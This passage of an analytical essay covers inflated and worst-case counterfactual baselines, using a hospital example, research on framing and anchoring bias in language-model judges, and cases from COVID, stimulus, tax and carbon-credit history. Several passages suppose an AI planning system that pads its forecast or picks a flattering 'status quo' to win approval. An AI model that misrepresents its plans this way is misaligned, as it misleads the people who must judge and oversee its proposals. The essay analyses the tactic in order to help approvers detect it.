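Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, while answers to different wordings disagreed 34% of the time.

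The follow-up also tested two remedies. Stating both probabilities in one standard form cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out the missing probability and base its advice on the underlying odds cut the share only to 22.8%. Giving the model both descriptions seems to work better than asking it to correct for having only one.

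The equivalent for baselines would be to print the plan's level and all four hospital comparisons together, but Zhang and colleagues tested only complementary probabilities. They also point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

### Does reasoning help?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles and found that changes of wording had little effect on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Among the leading commercial models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive. The 360 people in a matching experiment were less sensitive than the conversational models.

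The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. This is close to having a straight-line value function, for which the baseline does not affect the choice. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning leads models to choose this way.

But the whole study uses only three basic pairs of gambles. It also counts a model as consistent when its choice flips as gains become losses. That suits a test that turns winnings into losses of the same size, which is not quite the same as describing one outcome in two ways.

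Gemini 2.5 Pro was insensitive in Ge and colleagues' gambles but changed its answer in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% of those cases, more often than the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, using business scenarios with answers on a scale. The reasoning models were no less biased overall, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned longer.

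One explanation for the conflict is that reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. A model that knows every payoff and probability can work out which gamble is better on average, but no such calculation settles whether someone should accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success. The hospital plan falls between these two cases. A model could easily calculate that 110 is 20 fewer than 130, as long as the proposal contains both numbers.

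In Kraishan's framing results, gain and loss wording moved the answers of all seven models in the opposite direction to the one expected of people. There were only five framing scenarios, but the reversal was statistically reliable across them. Chandramouli and Gernand's models moved in the human direction. A proposer that has learned which wording persuades people could therefore put off a model by using it, and the reverse could happen with wording learned from models.

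Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a similar instability in Jev, a model built to give other software quick choices and probabilities. In the original disease problem, Jev chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording, so the wording barely affected its choices. But loss wording raised the probability it gave the risky option by about 34 percentage points. In an adapted version of the problem, loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points. Software that acts on the probability, not just the chosen option, could respond very differently to the two wordings.

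Apart from Jev, the newest models in these framing studies are from the generation of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. More capable models may do better, but the results so far don't show a steady improvement from which to extrapolate.

### Anchoring and contrast

A baseline can also influence a judgement simply because it is a large or small number. Anchoring pulls a judgement towards a number that someone has just seen, and contrast pushes it away. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of anchoring, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. With contrast, a pass rate of 77% would seem worse only because the reader had just seen a higher one.

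To put the two on one scale, let m be the judgement someone would make without seeing the baseline b. The judgement after seeing it is:

m + w(b − m)

If w is positive, the baseline acts as an anchor. If w is negative, it produces contrast.

A proposer who mentions 400 missed appointments presumably hopes to make 110 look small by contrast. But 400 may also act as an anchor on the manager's estimates, which can help or hurt the plan. Suppose she isn't sure of either forecast and shifts each a tenth of the way towards 400. Her estimate with the plan rises from 110 to 139, and her estimate without it rises from 130 to 157, so the benefit she expects falls from 20 to 18. If she is sure of the 110 and shifts only the other estimate, the benefit she expects rises to 47.

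(The manager in the previous section also arrived at 157 and 47, but she did so by treating the mention of 400 as evidence. An anchor can have the same effect when the number is plainly irrelevant.)

The second case may be more common, because anchors influence uncertain judgements more. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models (2026)* cites earlier work in which models with low confidence were easy to anchor even when accurate, and confident models could resist anchoring even when wrong. An approver often has good reason to be unsure what would happen without the plan, which is the estimate a proposer would most like to inflate.

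Anchoring in language models is well documented, but its strength varies greatly. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. As the total went from 2 to 12, the average sentence rose from 6.3 to 6.8 months. Between totals of 3 and 9, Jev's average sentence rose by only 0.3 months, whereas legal professionals' sentences rose by about two and a half months in the experiment that inspired this one.

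Some other models follow a number much more closely. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection (2026)* finds that GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closely tracked a count of a passage's errors when the prompt supplied one. Two Gemini models hardly did, and continued to count too few errors.

Researchers disagree about whether better models are harder to anchor. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments (2026)* cites two studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, and one in which stronger GPT models were still anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. In Kraishan's experiments, anchoring appeared in all seven models and was the only one of six biases that clearly ran in the same direction as it does in people.

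The order of evidence can have a related effect, and here there are results for newer models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions by searching a small set of documents. They varied only whether a document supporting the wrong answer or one supporting the right answer came first in the search results. Putting the wrong one first made Claude Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. (For Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell.)

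When the models received all the evidence at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This suggests that an approving model may do better if it is given the forecast, the present figure and the target at the start than if it has to look them up after reading the proposer's summary, though the experiment didn't test numerical baselines.

### When a low baseline backfires

A proposer might mention a poor earlier result to make the current plan look like an improvement. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that this can have the opposite effect. They asked eight language models to score 20 texts, including summaries and creative writing, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and previous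 score. That score was a random number below 4.

Seven of the eight models gave a decent text a lower score when shown a poor earlier score. If contrast had dominated, they would have scored it higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 on average and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 and its acceptance rate by 14 points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

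However, it isn't certain that the earlier score itself shifted the new one. The prompt also added an attempt number, which could have lowered scores by itself. An anchor of 1.0 should also lower a score more than an anchor of 3.9, yet GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing almost the same score with either. For a summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

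The first result looks more like a reaction to learning that somebody had already rejected the text than like anchoring. A human reviewer might react the same way, and that would often be reasonable if the earlier score were genuine. Either way, a planning system that mentions its plan's poor earlier scores could make approval less likely.

Simple instructions have a mixed record as remedies. On one summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score, and separately told it to assess each criterion step by step before scoring. Neither instruction reduced the overall effect, and the step-by-step one increased it by almost half.

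The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. Seeing an incorrect earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = .057).

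Kapetanovic and colleagues say the more direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt. An approver could likewise leave out the hospital's worst case of 400 if it has no bearing on the decision. But she needs the forecast of 130 to know what the plan would achieve.

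## Worst-case counterfactuals

The hospital's worst case of 400 missed appointments matters to the manager's decision if there is a real chance of it, and it deserves more weight the more likely it is. A proposer who uses a worst-case counterfactual treats the worst case as certain.

Suppose the hospital's forecasters see a 95% chance that patients will miss 130 appointments a month without the plan. They see a 5% chance that the old booking software will fail, in which case patients will miss 400. The most likely counterfactual is then 130 and the worst case is 400. The expected counterfactual is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

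0.95 × 130 + 0.05 × 400 = 143.5

If the plan is certain to lead to 110 missed appointments a month, its expected benefit is 143.5 − 110, or 33.5 fewer a month. A proposer who claims a benefit of 290 overstates it almost ninefold, while one who claims 20 understates it by ignoring the possible failure.

If the chance of failure is q, the expected benefit is 20 + 270q. This reaches 290 only if the software is certain to fail (q = 1). Even a claim of half that, 145, would require a 46% chance of failure.

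The calculation also assumes that the plan removes the risk. If the new software had a 2% chance of failing just as badly, the expected figure with the plan would be 115.8 and the benefit would shrink to 27.7. A proposer could still claim a benefit of 290 by comparing an ordinary month with the plan to the worst month without it, even though the worst month would be 400 with or without the plan.

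### What a distant baseline hides

Diminishing sensitivity makes rival plans look alike when the baseline is far from their outcomes. Percentages can have the same effect, even on a reader who weighs every appointment equally. Against a baseline of 400, the plan's 110 is a cut of 72.5% and a rival's 100 is a cut of 75%. Against a baseline of 130, the cuts are 15% and 23%. Doing nothing also looks impressive against 400, because its most likely result, 130, is a cut of 67.5%.

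"Do nothing" cases often leave out what people would do unprompted. If patients began to miss 400 appointments a month, receptionists would probably start phoning them and doctors would double-book. If this cut missed appointments to 250 a month, the expected counterfactual would be 136, and the plan's expected benefit would be 26 instead of 33.5.

This omission distorts the worst cases most, because people react more strongly to bigger problems. A forecast of 130 may need little correction for it, while a forecast of 400 may need a lot. (AI developers who argue that a rival would do the same thing anyway make the opposite assumption, that others would fully replace what they do.)

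### The 2.2 million deaths

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known "do nothing" projection of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They simulated how the virus would spread through homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community, and projected about 2.2 million deaths in the United States if governments took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour. They called this case unlikely, and thought people were highly likely to change their behaviour even without government orders.

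The projection was therefore a worst case for behaviour but not for the virus. It used the team's central estimate that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. In the equivalent projection for Great Britain, raising that number to 2.6 increased deaths from 510,000 to 550,000.

At a briefing on 29 March, President Trump extended the national guidelines on social distancing by a month. He said that 2.2 million people could die "if we did nothing", and that if the country held deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job" (White House, 2020). Two days later, Deborah Birx presented a slide with the same comparison at another briefing (White House, 2020). She gave a range of 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without mitigation, so the president had used the top of the range.

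Whether this was a false counterfactual depends on who "we" are. If the word covers everything Americans did to avoid infection, 2.2 million is a fair summary of the projection, but if it means the government, the comparison overstates the effect of official measures, because people would have taken many precautions anyway. Foot traffic at American businesses fell by more than 60 percentage points early in the pandemic, and legal shutdown orders explain only about 7 of those points. The drop was larger where more people had died locally, which suggests that fear of infection kept customers away. However, the president's guidelines were advice, not law, so they may have caused some of the voluntary drop.

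The baseline also made very different outcomes look similar. Against 2.2 million deaths, 100,000 is a 95% reduction and 200,000 is a 91% reduction, although the second means twice as many deaths. Trump used the same figure to defend the $2.2 trillion relief package, which he said "no longer sounds like a lot" by comparison. The package may have helped people stay at home, but 2.2 million was the projection for no response at all rather than for a response without the package.

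Ferguson and colleagues argued for strict measures by comparing the effects of a milder policy with what hospitals could handle. They found that even the best policy for slowing the epidemic, rather than stopping it, would leave 1.1 to 1.2 million Americans dead and require at least eight times as many hospital beds as were available in an emergency. This argument would hold even if the estimate of 2.2 million deaths in the "do nothing" case were far off.

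Later events could test the forecast for the plan, but not the counterfactual. Atkeson (2023), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on U.S. Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, cites an official count of 1.13 million American deaths through June 2023. This is more than five times the top of the White House range, but it covers three years, so it would be unfair to judge a March 2020 forecast by it alone. Compared with 2.2 million, that count still looks like a success that halved the number of deaths, because a baseline that high makes it very hard for a plan to look like a failure.

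The 2.2 million wasn't absurd, however. In a later paper with almost the same title, Atkeson and Kissler (2024) conclude that without changes in behaviour the vast majority of Americans would have caught the virus before vaccines arrived. Ferguson and colleagues had projected 81%. The unlikely part of the worst case was the assumption that people would carry on as normal. Even experts who expected people to react underestimated how much, and Atkeson and Kissler argue that behaviour changed more, and for longer, than models had projected.

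Some later estimates appear to confirm the worst case but don't. Atkeson estimates that about 1.91 million Americans would have died without vaccines, close to the 2.2 million figure, but in his scenario people still change their behaviour in response to deaths. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports an estimate that researchers made by subtracting observed deaths from the number their model predicted without interventions. If that prediction was too high, the estimate of lives saved is too high by the same amount, and a more accurate death count wouldn't reveal the error.

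### Unemployment with and without the stimulus

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists working for the incoming Obama administration, published a chart forecasting US unemployment with and without a proposed stimulus. For the end of 2010 they forecast about 7.0% with the plan and 8.8% without it. The baseline was an ordinary forecast, not a worst case, and it proved far too mild. *Did the Stimulus Stimulate?* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2011) shows that actual unemployment rose faster than even the forecast without the plan. It peaked at 10.0% in October 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009*.

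Opponents treated the chart as proof that the stimulus had failed. In *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), House Republicans compared the promised jobs with an unemployment rate of 10%. Supporters replied, as in The New Republic's *Five Years Later, the Recovery Act Still Isn't Getting Enough Credit*, that Romer and Bernstein had misjudged the severity of the crisis, not the stimulus.

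The chart can't show whether the plan worked, because a plan can reduce missed appointments and still leave them above both lines. Suppose the hospital adopts its plan and patients then miss 135 appointments a month, more than the 110 forecast with the plan and the 130 forecast without it. Because the hospital sees only the 135, it can't tell whether patients would otherwise have missed 155, in which case the plan prevented 20, or 125, in which case it added 10.

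The timing of the error favours the supporters' explanation. In December 2008 a panel of private forecasters expected unemployment of 7.3% in the first quarter of 2009, but it was 8.3%, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014). By the end of March only $11 billion of the $787 billion stimulus had gone out, according to the Council's second quarterly review of the law's effects (2010). The forecast was thus a full point too low before the stimulus could have had much effect. By the second quarter the panel's error was 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 1.8-point benefit that Romer and Bernstein expected from the plan.

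This shows that the baseline was wrong, but not that the stimulus worked, and most later evaluations didn't show that either. Feyrer and Sacerdote point out that evaluators on both sides mainly reused the kinds of models that had originally supported their case. These evaluators simulated the economy with and without the stimulus and took the difference, so the actual path of unemployment barely affected their answer.

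The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2009) illustrates how little such estimates moved. In March 2009 the office estimated that the law would lower third-quarter unemployment by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. In November, after months of much higher unemployment than forecasters had expected, it estimated 0.3 to 0.9. The office's director wrote that new data added little because nobody could observe how the economy would have performed without the law.

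The Council of Economic Advisers, which Romer now chaired, drew a new baseline from the past behaviour of output and employment. The economy had done much better after the stimulus began than this baseline predicted. But Campbell objected in *Did the Stimulus Create Jobs?* that the council's claims about jobs rested on a newly constructed "it would have been worse" forecast. Her suspicion is reasonable when a proposer draws the new baseline after seeing the results, even if the method is sound. In February 2009, before the law passed, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* had complained that the original forecast offered "no useful standard" for measuring results.

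Feyrer and Sacerdote found a better check by comparing states that received different amounts of money. A simple comparison could mislead, because the states in the most trouble might also receive the most. They therefore used differences in spending associated with the seniority of a state's House members, which presumably had little to do with how badly the recession had hit the state. They estimated one extra job for every $170,000 spent, though comparing spending month by month within states gave a figure of about $400,000 per job.

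These results implied that each dollar of stimulus added between $0.50 and $1 to the economy's output, somewhat less than the administration had assumed. Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, updated the analysis of the stimulus, reviewed similar studies and put the effect within a region at $1.80. The range is wide. Comparisons between states miss anything that affected all of them alike, such as a rise in national confidence, but they don't depend on a forecast of national unemployment. The hospital could do something similar by introducing the new software in half its clinics, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest.

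In 2009, Romer and Bernstein noted that some private forecasters expected unemployment as high as 11% without action. If Romer and Bernstein had used that figure as their baseline, the peak of 10% would have looked like a success, even though the policy and the economy would have been the same. A proposer who expects people to judge a plan against its original chart therefore has a perverse incentive to start from the gloomiest forecast available.

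### When the worst case belongs in the proposal

A counterfactual that leaves out a rare disaster misrepresents a plan meant to prevent it. Suppose the hospital could buy a backup booking system that removes the 5% risk of failure but makes ordinary booking slightly slower, so that patients miss 132 appointments a month instead of 130. That is 2 more missed appointments than in the most likely counterfactual, but 11.5 fewer than in the expected counterfactual of 143.5. A manager who saw only the first comparison would reject the backup without learning that it was meant to prevent a failure.

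She may also have good reason to give a month with 400 missed appointments more weight than it gets in the average. A hospital can absorb a few extra missed appointments every month more easily than hundreds at once, just as a homeowner may sensibly pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. So the proposal should describe the failure itself, not just include it in an average.

The manager also needs to know the probability of the failure, the expected figure without the plan, and the results of the other options measured in the same way. Suppose one of them is to send patients text-message reminders, which would reduce missed appointments to 100 in an ordinary month but do nothing to prevent a failure.

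| Option | Most likely | Worst case | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 130 | 400 (5% chance) | 143.5 |
| Backup system | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Text reminders | 100 | 400 (5% chance) | 115 |

A proposal that described the backup as "268 fewer than the worst case" and the reminders as "30 fewer than forecast" would make the backup look far better. The table shows that the reminders do better on average, by 17 appointments a month. The manager can still choose the backup if she is worried enough about a failure, but she can see how many appointments she would give up on average.

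Often nobody knows the probability of a rare disaster with any precision. The proposer can then work out how likely it would have to be for the plan to pay off. Without the backup, the expected number of missed appointments is 130 + 270q, which exceeds 132 when q is above about 0.7%. The manager doesn't have to decide whether the risk is 3% or 8%, only whether it is clearly above 0.7%. (She would need a separate threshold for the comparison with the reminders.)

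She won't learn much from experience for a while after the purchase. If the old software has a 5% chance of failing each month, independently of other months, it would have a 54% chance of getting through a whole year without failing. A trouble-free first year is therefore equally weak evidence that the backup prevented anything and that the hospital didn't need it.

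## Inflated and projected status quos

A planning system that never mentions a worst case can still make its plan look better by comparing it with "the status quo". The phrase can mean the present level, the present trend continued or the present rules continued. These baselines can differ widely, even though "the status quo" sounds like the most neutral choice.

Suppose the hospital's rules say it will start charging patients for missed appointments in January, which would bring the monthly figure down to 95. The hospital has postponed this charge every year for five years. The forecast of 130 assumes that the hospital will postpone it again, whatever happens to the software, and that bookings will keep growing as they have this year.

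| Meaning of "status quo" | Missed appointments a month | The plan's 110, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 100 | 10 worse |
| Present trend continued | 130 | 20 better |
| Present rules continued, as written | 95 | 15 worse |

The planning system turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 20 by moving from the first row to the second, without saying anything false.

Comparing the plan with a forecast can be legitimate, since an honest forecast of 130 is the counterfactual. But while the manager can check the present level by counting, she has to trust whoever made the forecast, and that may be the proposer. If the planning system pads the forecast to 150, an error of only about 15%, the plan's apparent benefit doubles from 20 to 40. The baseline is then an inflated status quo, like a shop's exaggerated "was" price. A projected baseline can also rise without any padding, as it may for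 AI developers who count their rivals' models as part of the present risk.

### Two baselines for one tax bill

The third meaning, present rules, caused a dispute over trillions of dollars in the United States in 2025. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals, but only until the end of 2025. House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025) attributes the expiry date to the Byrd Rule, which bars measures in reconciliation bills that increase the deficit after ten years. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Republicans used it again in 2025 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made most of the cuts permanent.

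A current-law baseline assumes that laws will operate as written. If tax cuts are scheduled to expire, it assumes that they will and that revenue will rise, so a bill that extends them counts as adding to the deficit. Laws passed in 1974 and 1985 require the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, to build its baseline roughly this way.

A current-policy baseline assumes that current tax cuts will continue, so extending them costs nothing. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose this baseline for the Senate. The 2025 budget resolution gave him the authority to adjust the baseline for current tax policy (CBO 2025, notes). The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and CBO then measured the bill against a baseline that already included those extensions.

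The office published both estimates, which cover 2025 to 2034:

| Effect on deficits | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Senate bill | Nearly $3.3 trillion higher | $508 billion lower |
| Finance Committee's part | Nearly $3.5 trillion higher | $0.3 trillion lower |

In both rows, the estimates differ by about $3.8 trillion, the cost of the extensions that the second baseline already includes. The bill's provisions and the deficits that would follow are the same in both columns.

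The $508 billion means that the bill would add about that much less to deficits than extending all the expiring tax cuts would, as *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* explains. That paper is from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. The figure doesn't mean that deficits would fall from their present level. Some journalists got the sign wrong. Dillard (2025), in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*, reported the figure as a cost, while the later version of Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) correctly calls it a saving. The tables add to the confusion, because a minus sign means a lower deficit in CBO's and a higher one in CRFB's.

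The baseline also determined whether the bill complied with the Senate's limits. The budget resolution allowed the Finance Committee to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the Finance Committee's part of the bill would exceed that amount on CBO's own baseline, and whether it would increase deficits after 2034. CBO answered yes to both in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). A day earlier, according to The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule*, CBO's director had told Graham that the same text met both limits on the current-policy baseline.

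Both letters were correct. The baseline mattered whether or not any senator felt a gain or a loss, because the limits worked like the manager's crude rule of approving anything that counts as an improvement. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) gives CBO's estimate that the final version would add $3.4 trillion to deficits, measured against the current-law baseline.

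### Would the tax cuts have expired?

Defenders of the current-policy baseline argue that expiry was never realistic. Graham treated the extension as a continuation of existing policy. Driessen, a critic of the method, describes its rationale in *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making* (2025) as the idea that taxpayers expected the cuts to continue. Congress had set a precedent for that expectation by extending tax cuts passed under George W. Bush. Driessen also notes that the Bush and Obama administrations used current-policy baselines in their budget presentations.

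Defenders add that the official baseline doesn't strictly follow the law. It assumes that some large spending programmes will continue after their legal authority runs out, so extending an expiring programme can be scored as free, while extending an expiring tax cut is not. Deloitte (2026) points out that CBO also assumes that fuel and aviation taxes paid into dedicated trust funds will continue past their expiry dates.

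This is a decent argument about what was likely to happen, but a baseline should show what would happen without the plan. The hospital would postpone its charge with or without the new software. But the Senate bill was itself the extension, so a forecast that the tax cuts would continue was partly a forecast that the bill would pass. Defenders can reply that Congress would otherwise have passed another bill to save most of the cuts. That may well be true, but that bill would have had the same cost.

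Critics mainly object that the cost of extending the tax cuts is never counted. The 2017 estimate left out the later years because the cuts were set to expire, and the 2025 estimate left them out because the new baseline assumed the cuts would continue. If Congress passed a tax cut costing $100 billion a year for three years, then extended it for the other seven years of the decade, this method would count $300 billion for the first law and nothing for the extension, leaving out $700 billion.

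| Baseline | Cost counted at first | Cost counted on extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law both times | $300 billion | $700 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Current policy both times | $1,000 billion | $0 | $1,000 billion |
| Current law, then current policy | $300 billion | $0 | $300 billion |

The second row treats even a new temporary cut as lasting, since later baselines will assume that it continues. Either rule counts the full cost once if Congress uses it consistently, but switching between them leaves $700 billion of the cost uncounted.

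The Senate's estimate for the 2025 bill also applied different rules to existing and new tax cuts. In *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts*, CRFB objects that the Senate assumed existing tax cuts would continue but new ones would not. New tax breaks for tips and overtime run only through 2028, and the estimate counted only those years. The Finance Committee put the cost of its tax proposals at $441 billion, while CRFB put it at $4.2 trillion relative to current law. CBO later estimated that making ten of the enacted law's temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

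This inconsistency is harder to defend than the current-policy baseline itself. If tax cuts tend to last past their expiry dates, the new ones probably will too. House Budget Committee Democrats say nobody had officially directed CBO to score tax cuts this way before. They also quote budget experts from both parties who saw no point in budget enforcement "if Congress gets to pick the score it wants".

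The Senate has had less reason to use the method in 2026. CBO's *Reconciliation Legislation of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2026) measures that year's bill against the office's own February baseline, but the bill would not affect revenue, so a baseline for tax policy would have made no difference. In April 2026 a senator introduced a bill to clarify that the official baseline rests on current laws, and PolicySoup's *S. 4372 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Budget Committee. The tax breaks for tips and overtime will be a better test when they are about to expire, because extending them will count as free if the Senate uses the 2025 method again.

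### Forests that would have been cut down

Graham's baseline could be checked against a published alternative, but buyers of forest carbon credits usually had only the seller's forecast. A project that protects tropical forest earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it keeps out of the atmosphere, and companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. These are called REDD+ projects, after a United Nations scheme for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

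Under the older rules of Verra, which certifies many of these projects, developers themselves forecast how much forest would disappear without the project. They chose a reference area meant to resemble the project area, measured past deforestation there and projected it forward. The number of credits depended on the gap between the forecast and the actual loss, so a developer could get more credits to sell by padding the forecast, just as the planning system might pad its 130.

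West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested the forecasts of 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas with similar features and a similar history of deforestation. They then compared deforestation in the project and the control over the same years. Unlike a forecast, this comparison accounts for later changes that affect both, such as shifts in the economy or government policy.

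Only eight of the 26 sites analysed showed some evidence of having reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough data for a comparison of credits. By their own forecasts, these projects could have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that only 5.4 million of those, or 6.1%, matched real reductions in emissions.

West and colleagues suggest three reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extrapolated in good faith from alarming but outdated trends. Verra's rules fixed baselines for ten years, which discouraged corrections when conditions changed. Developers may also have raised their forecasts strategically to sell more credits. The researchers can't determine from their study which reasons apply, but the credits are worthless to a buyer whichever is true.

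Verra rejected the findings in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), arguing that the study covered only about a quarter of Verra's registered projects and that a synthetic control is only another guess at the counterfactual. Some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project, probably in a different type of forest, and two projects had just one control area each. Verra also objected that the study ignored local causes of deforestation and used unsuitable satellite data. Verra has an obvious interest in the result, but several of its objections are reasonable, and later researchers tested some of them.

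*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It combines six evaluations of 44 projects, including those by West and colleagues and by Tang, Yang and colleagues (*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, 2025). West is also an author of the 2026 paper, so it isn't a wholly independent check on his work. Its findings are more favorable to the projects, since 36 of the 44 lost less forest than their controls did, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12.

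Using their own baselines, the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4.

Swinfield and colleagues also tested Verra's argument that the independent satellite data missed deforestation that the projects' own data had caught. Inside the projects, the independent data showed more deforestation than the projects' data did, with a median loss of 0.26% of the forest a year against 0.17%. Under a broader definition of forest, the two sources roughly agreed, which doesn't support Verra's argument either. The researchers couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas because project documents seldom reported deforestation there.

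In the 17 projects that supplied maps, the reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, both of which tend to go with more clearing. The reference areas lost about 1.7 times as much forest as the matched controls, though with so few projects that difference could be chance. The forecasting models seem to have inflated the figures further. Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and for four projects one of those methods gave results close to the independent estimates. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still get an inflated status quo by picking the most generous method.

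The objection about local causes is the hardest to answer, because researchers can't adjust for what they haven't measured. Suppose developers chose forests under some local threat that the satellite data don't show. The matched controls would have faced less danger than the project forests, and the projects would have saved more than the evaluations suggest. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They studied 23 projects that had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated.

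The researchers compared possible hidden factors with accessibility, the strongest factor they could measure. Five of the 23 projects had claimed no more than the researchers' estimate. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would raise that number to 10, one twice as strong to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, since a factor twice as strong would explain most of the projects. But nobody has identified such a factor, and even one three times as strong would leave six projects unexplained, including those with the largest discrepancies.

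### Taking the forecast away from developers

Verra had begun to change its rules while this argument was going on. In November 2023 it released VM0048, a method under which developers no longer forecast deforestation themselves. Contractors working for Verra first estimate deforestation for a whole country, state or province, using its average over about ten years. They then map which forests are most at risk and give each project a share of the total according to its risk. A developer can't raise its baseline by choosing a convenient reference area, and the shares can't add up to more than the total. Baselines now last six years instead of ten.

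The change has been slow. Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025) reports that Verra finished the first maps, for two Brazilian states, in June 2025. According to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*, final maps were available for nine jurisdictions by May 2026, but Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia were still waiting, partly because sparse dryland forest is hard to map.

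*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, reported that the first credits under the new method were close to being issued that April. Its preliminary analysis of 15 established Brazilian projects found that the new baselines would cut their credits by about 40% on average, and by 90% or more for some. Once the final maps for an area have been out for six months, existing projects there must switch to the new method at their next verification. Some asked for verification before that deadline. Of nine projects with pending verifications in Peru and three Brazilian states, six looked likely to keep their old baselines for another round. Calyx Global says that some of these developers couldn't wait for the maps and others chose not to.

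A 40% cut would be large but might not be enough. A project that had claimed four times what it should have would still be claiming 2.4 times the correct amount. The 15 Brazilian projects may have exaggerated less than that, and Calyx Global finds that the new maps agree closely with its own assessments. It also lists ways in which a project could still earn too many credits. Developers still choose the figure for how much carbon a hectare of forest holds, and they monitor forest loss in their own projects.

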